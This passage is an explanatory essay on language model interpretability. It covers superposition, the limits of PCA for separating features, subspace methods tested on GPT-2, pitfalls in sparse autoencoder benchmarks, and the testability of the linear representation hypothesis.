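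A space with 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 principal components. A language model may need to represent many more features than that, and it can do so by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. The earlier example of military, music and gardening words is a small case, with three topics sharing a plane.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate storing a feature from reading it. The internal vector is a sum of feature directions $a_j$, each multiplied by its strength $z_j$, and a probe $b_i$ reads feature $i$ with an inner product:

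$$b_i\cdot h=z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

The first term is the signal if $b_i\cdot a_i=1$. The sum is interference from the other features. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, each inner product in the sum is typically about 0.02. With ten other features active at strength 1, the interference is usually around 0.07, which is tolerable. With a thousand, it is around 0.66 and obscures the signal.

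Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough when the features can be read by any method, however complex. Garg and colleagues prove that reading them by inner products needs at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, and that about $k^2\log m$ is enough. So the number of stored features, unlike the number active at once, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

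PCA can fail to separate features even when the space has as many dimensions as features. Suppose the features "cat" and "happy" have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read them perfectly, since each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. But if the features vary independently and by the same amount, the first principal component lies halfway between their directions, so it mixes "cat" with "happy". The second component, which has a quarter of the first's variance, contrasts them.

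Perpendicular subspaces may separate features better than single axes. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained a small network to store 40 features in 12 numbers. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time, just as the subject of a sentence can't be both Alice and Bob. The network put the groups in two perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each, and lost only about 6 per cent of the variance. Twelve axes are too few to give each of the 40 features its own, but two subspaces are enough to separate the groups.

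Huang and Hahn then looked for such subspaces in GPT-2 Small by rotating its internal vectors until each one had close neighbours within every subspace. To test the result, they replaced the contents of one subspace with those from a different input and measured how much the output changed. If a subspace holds one variable, such as the previous token, most of the effect of changing that variable should come from that subspace. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly across the subspaces and approaches 1 when it is all in one.

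| Subspaces from | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| a random rotation | 0.21 |
| PCA, two ways of ordering the components | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Huang and Hahn's rotation | 0.71 |

The averages cover five tests with three versions of the measure each, and Huang and Hahn's rotation beat both PCA versions in 14 of the 15 comparisons. All the methods used subspace sizes chosen for that rotation, which gives it some advantage. PCA did better than chance, so high-variance directions are related to the variables GPT-2 computes with, but they don't separate those variables well.

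### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Huang and Hahn's numbers measure effects on the output, and a subspace can have a strong effect without being interpretable. To find interpretable features, most researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which can have many more features than the model has dimensions. *ICA Lens* (2026) argues that ICA needs less compute than sparse autoencoders but has received much less attention in language models. ICA has lacked reliable fitting procedures, tools for browsing its features, and standard ways for people to annotate them. *ICA Lens* adds these, along with a set of evaluations. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison by extracting features with sparse autoencoders, PCA, ICA and random directions, using factual prompts such as "Somalia is located in".

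Scores in such comparisons can be misleading. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most. Another model then uses the description to predict which of 14 texts activate the feature. The feature is active in four of these texts, and the other ten are chosen at random. If it is inactive in all ten, a model that always answers "inactive" is right 71 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.75 would be only slightly better than what a model could get without the description.

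The test also suits sparse features better than principal components. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most texts, so it is clear when the feature is active. A principal component is non-zero on nearly every text and has two poles, so the evaluator has to choose a pole and a cut-off. A lower score for PCA might partly reflect that choice.

The title of another study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), implies that a high score on these metrics doesn't show that features reflect anything the model learned, since features from an untrained network may score about as well. A comparison of PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders should therefore include the same methods applied to an untrained model.

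### When a linear representation is testable

Many of these methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They argue that the hypothesis can't be tested in its usual form. The circle of months already refutes the claim that *all* features are single directions. No failure counts against the weaker claim that *some* are, since the feature in question may not be one of them.

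Their solution is to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data before making a claim. A feature is then linearly represented if a linear readout predicts it on those data with an error below a stated limit. Their survey gives examples of how much each choice matters.

- **Feature:** In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout could tell black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. It could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99 per cent.
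- **Data:** GloVe vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.
- **Place:** Linear readouts of sentiment work best in the middle layers, whereas Nava and Wyart found hierarchies more clearly in the output vectors.

Whether a linear map works also depends on the relation. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map could get from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that such maps exist when the two names often occur together in the training text and tend to be missing when they rarely do. They leave open whether co-occurrence causes the maps to form.

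They also want researchers to say whether they claim that a feature can be read from the vectors or that the model uses it. By this standard, Nava and Wyart's result is a claim about how Gemma 2B's output vectors arrange particular sets of nouns. It doesn't automatically extend to Gemma's middle layers, to verbs, or to the much larger models now in use.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that researchers should state which changes of coordinates leave a claim true. This matters for principal components because the direction with the most variance depends on how length is measured. A model's attention layers look up information from earlier tokens by taking inner products between "query" and "key" vectors. In the standard design, stretching one axis of the queries and shrinking the matching axis of the keys by the same factor leaves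 the model's output unchanged but can change the keys' first principal component. The same is true of word2vec's separate word and context tables.

The leading components of the keys therefore depend on the choice of weights, and could differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. This particular rescaling doesn't change the vectors passed from layer to layer, where Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months.
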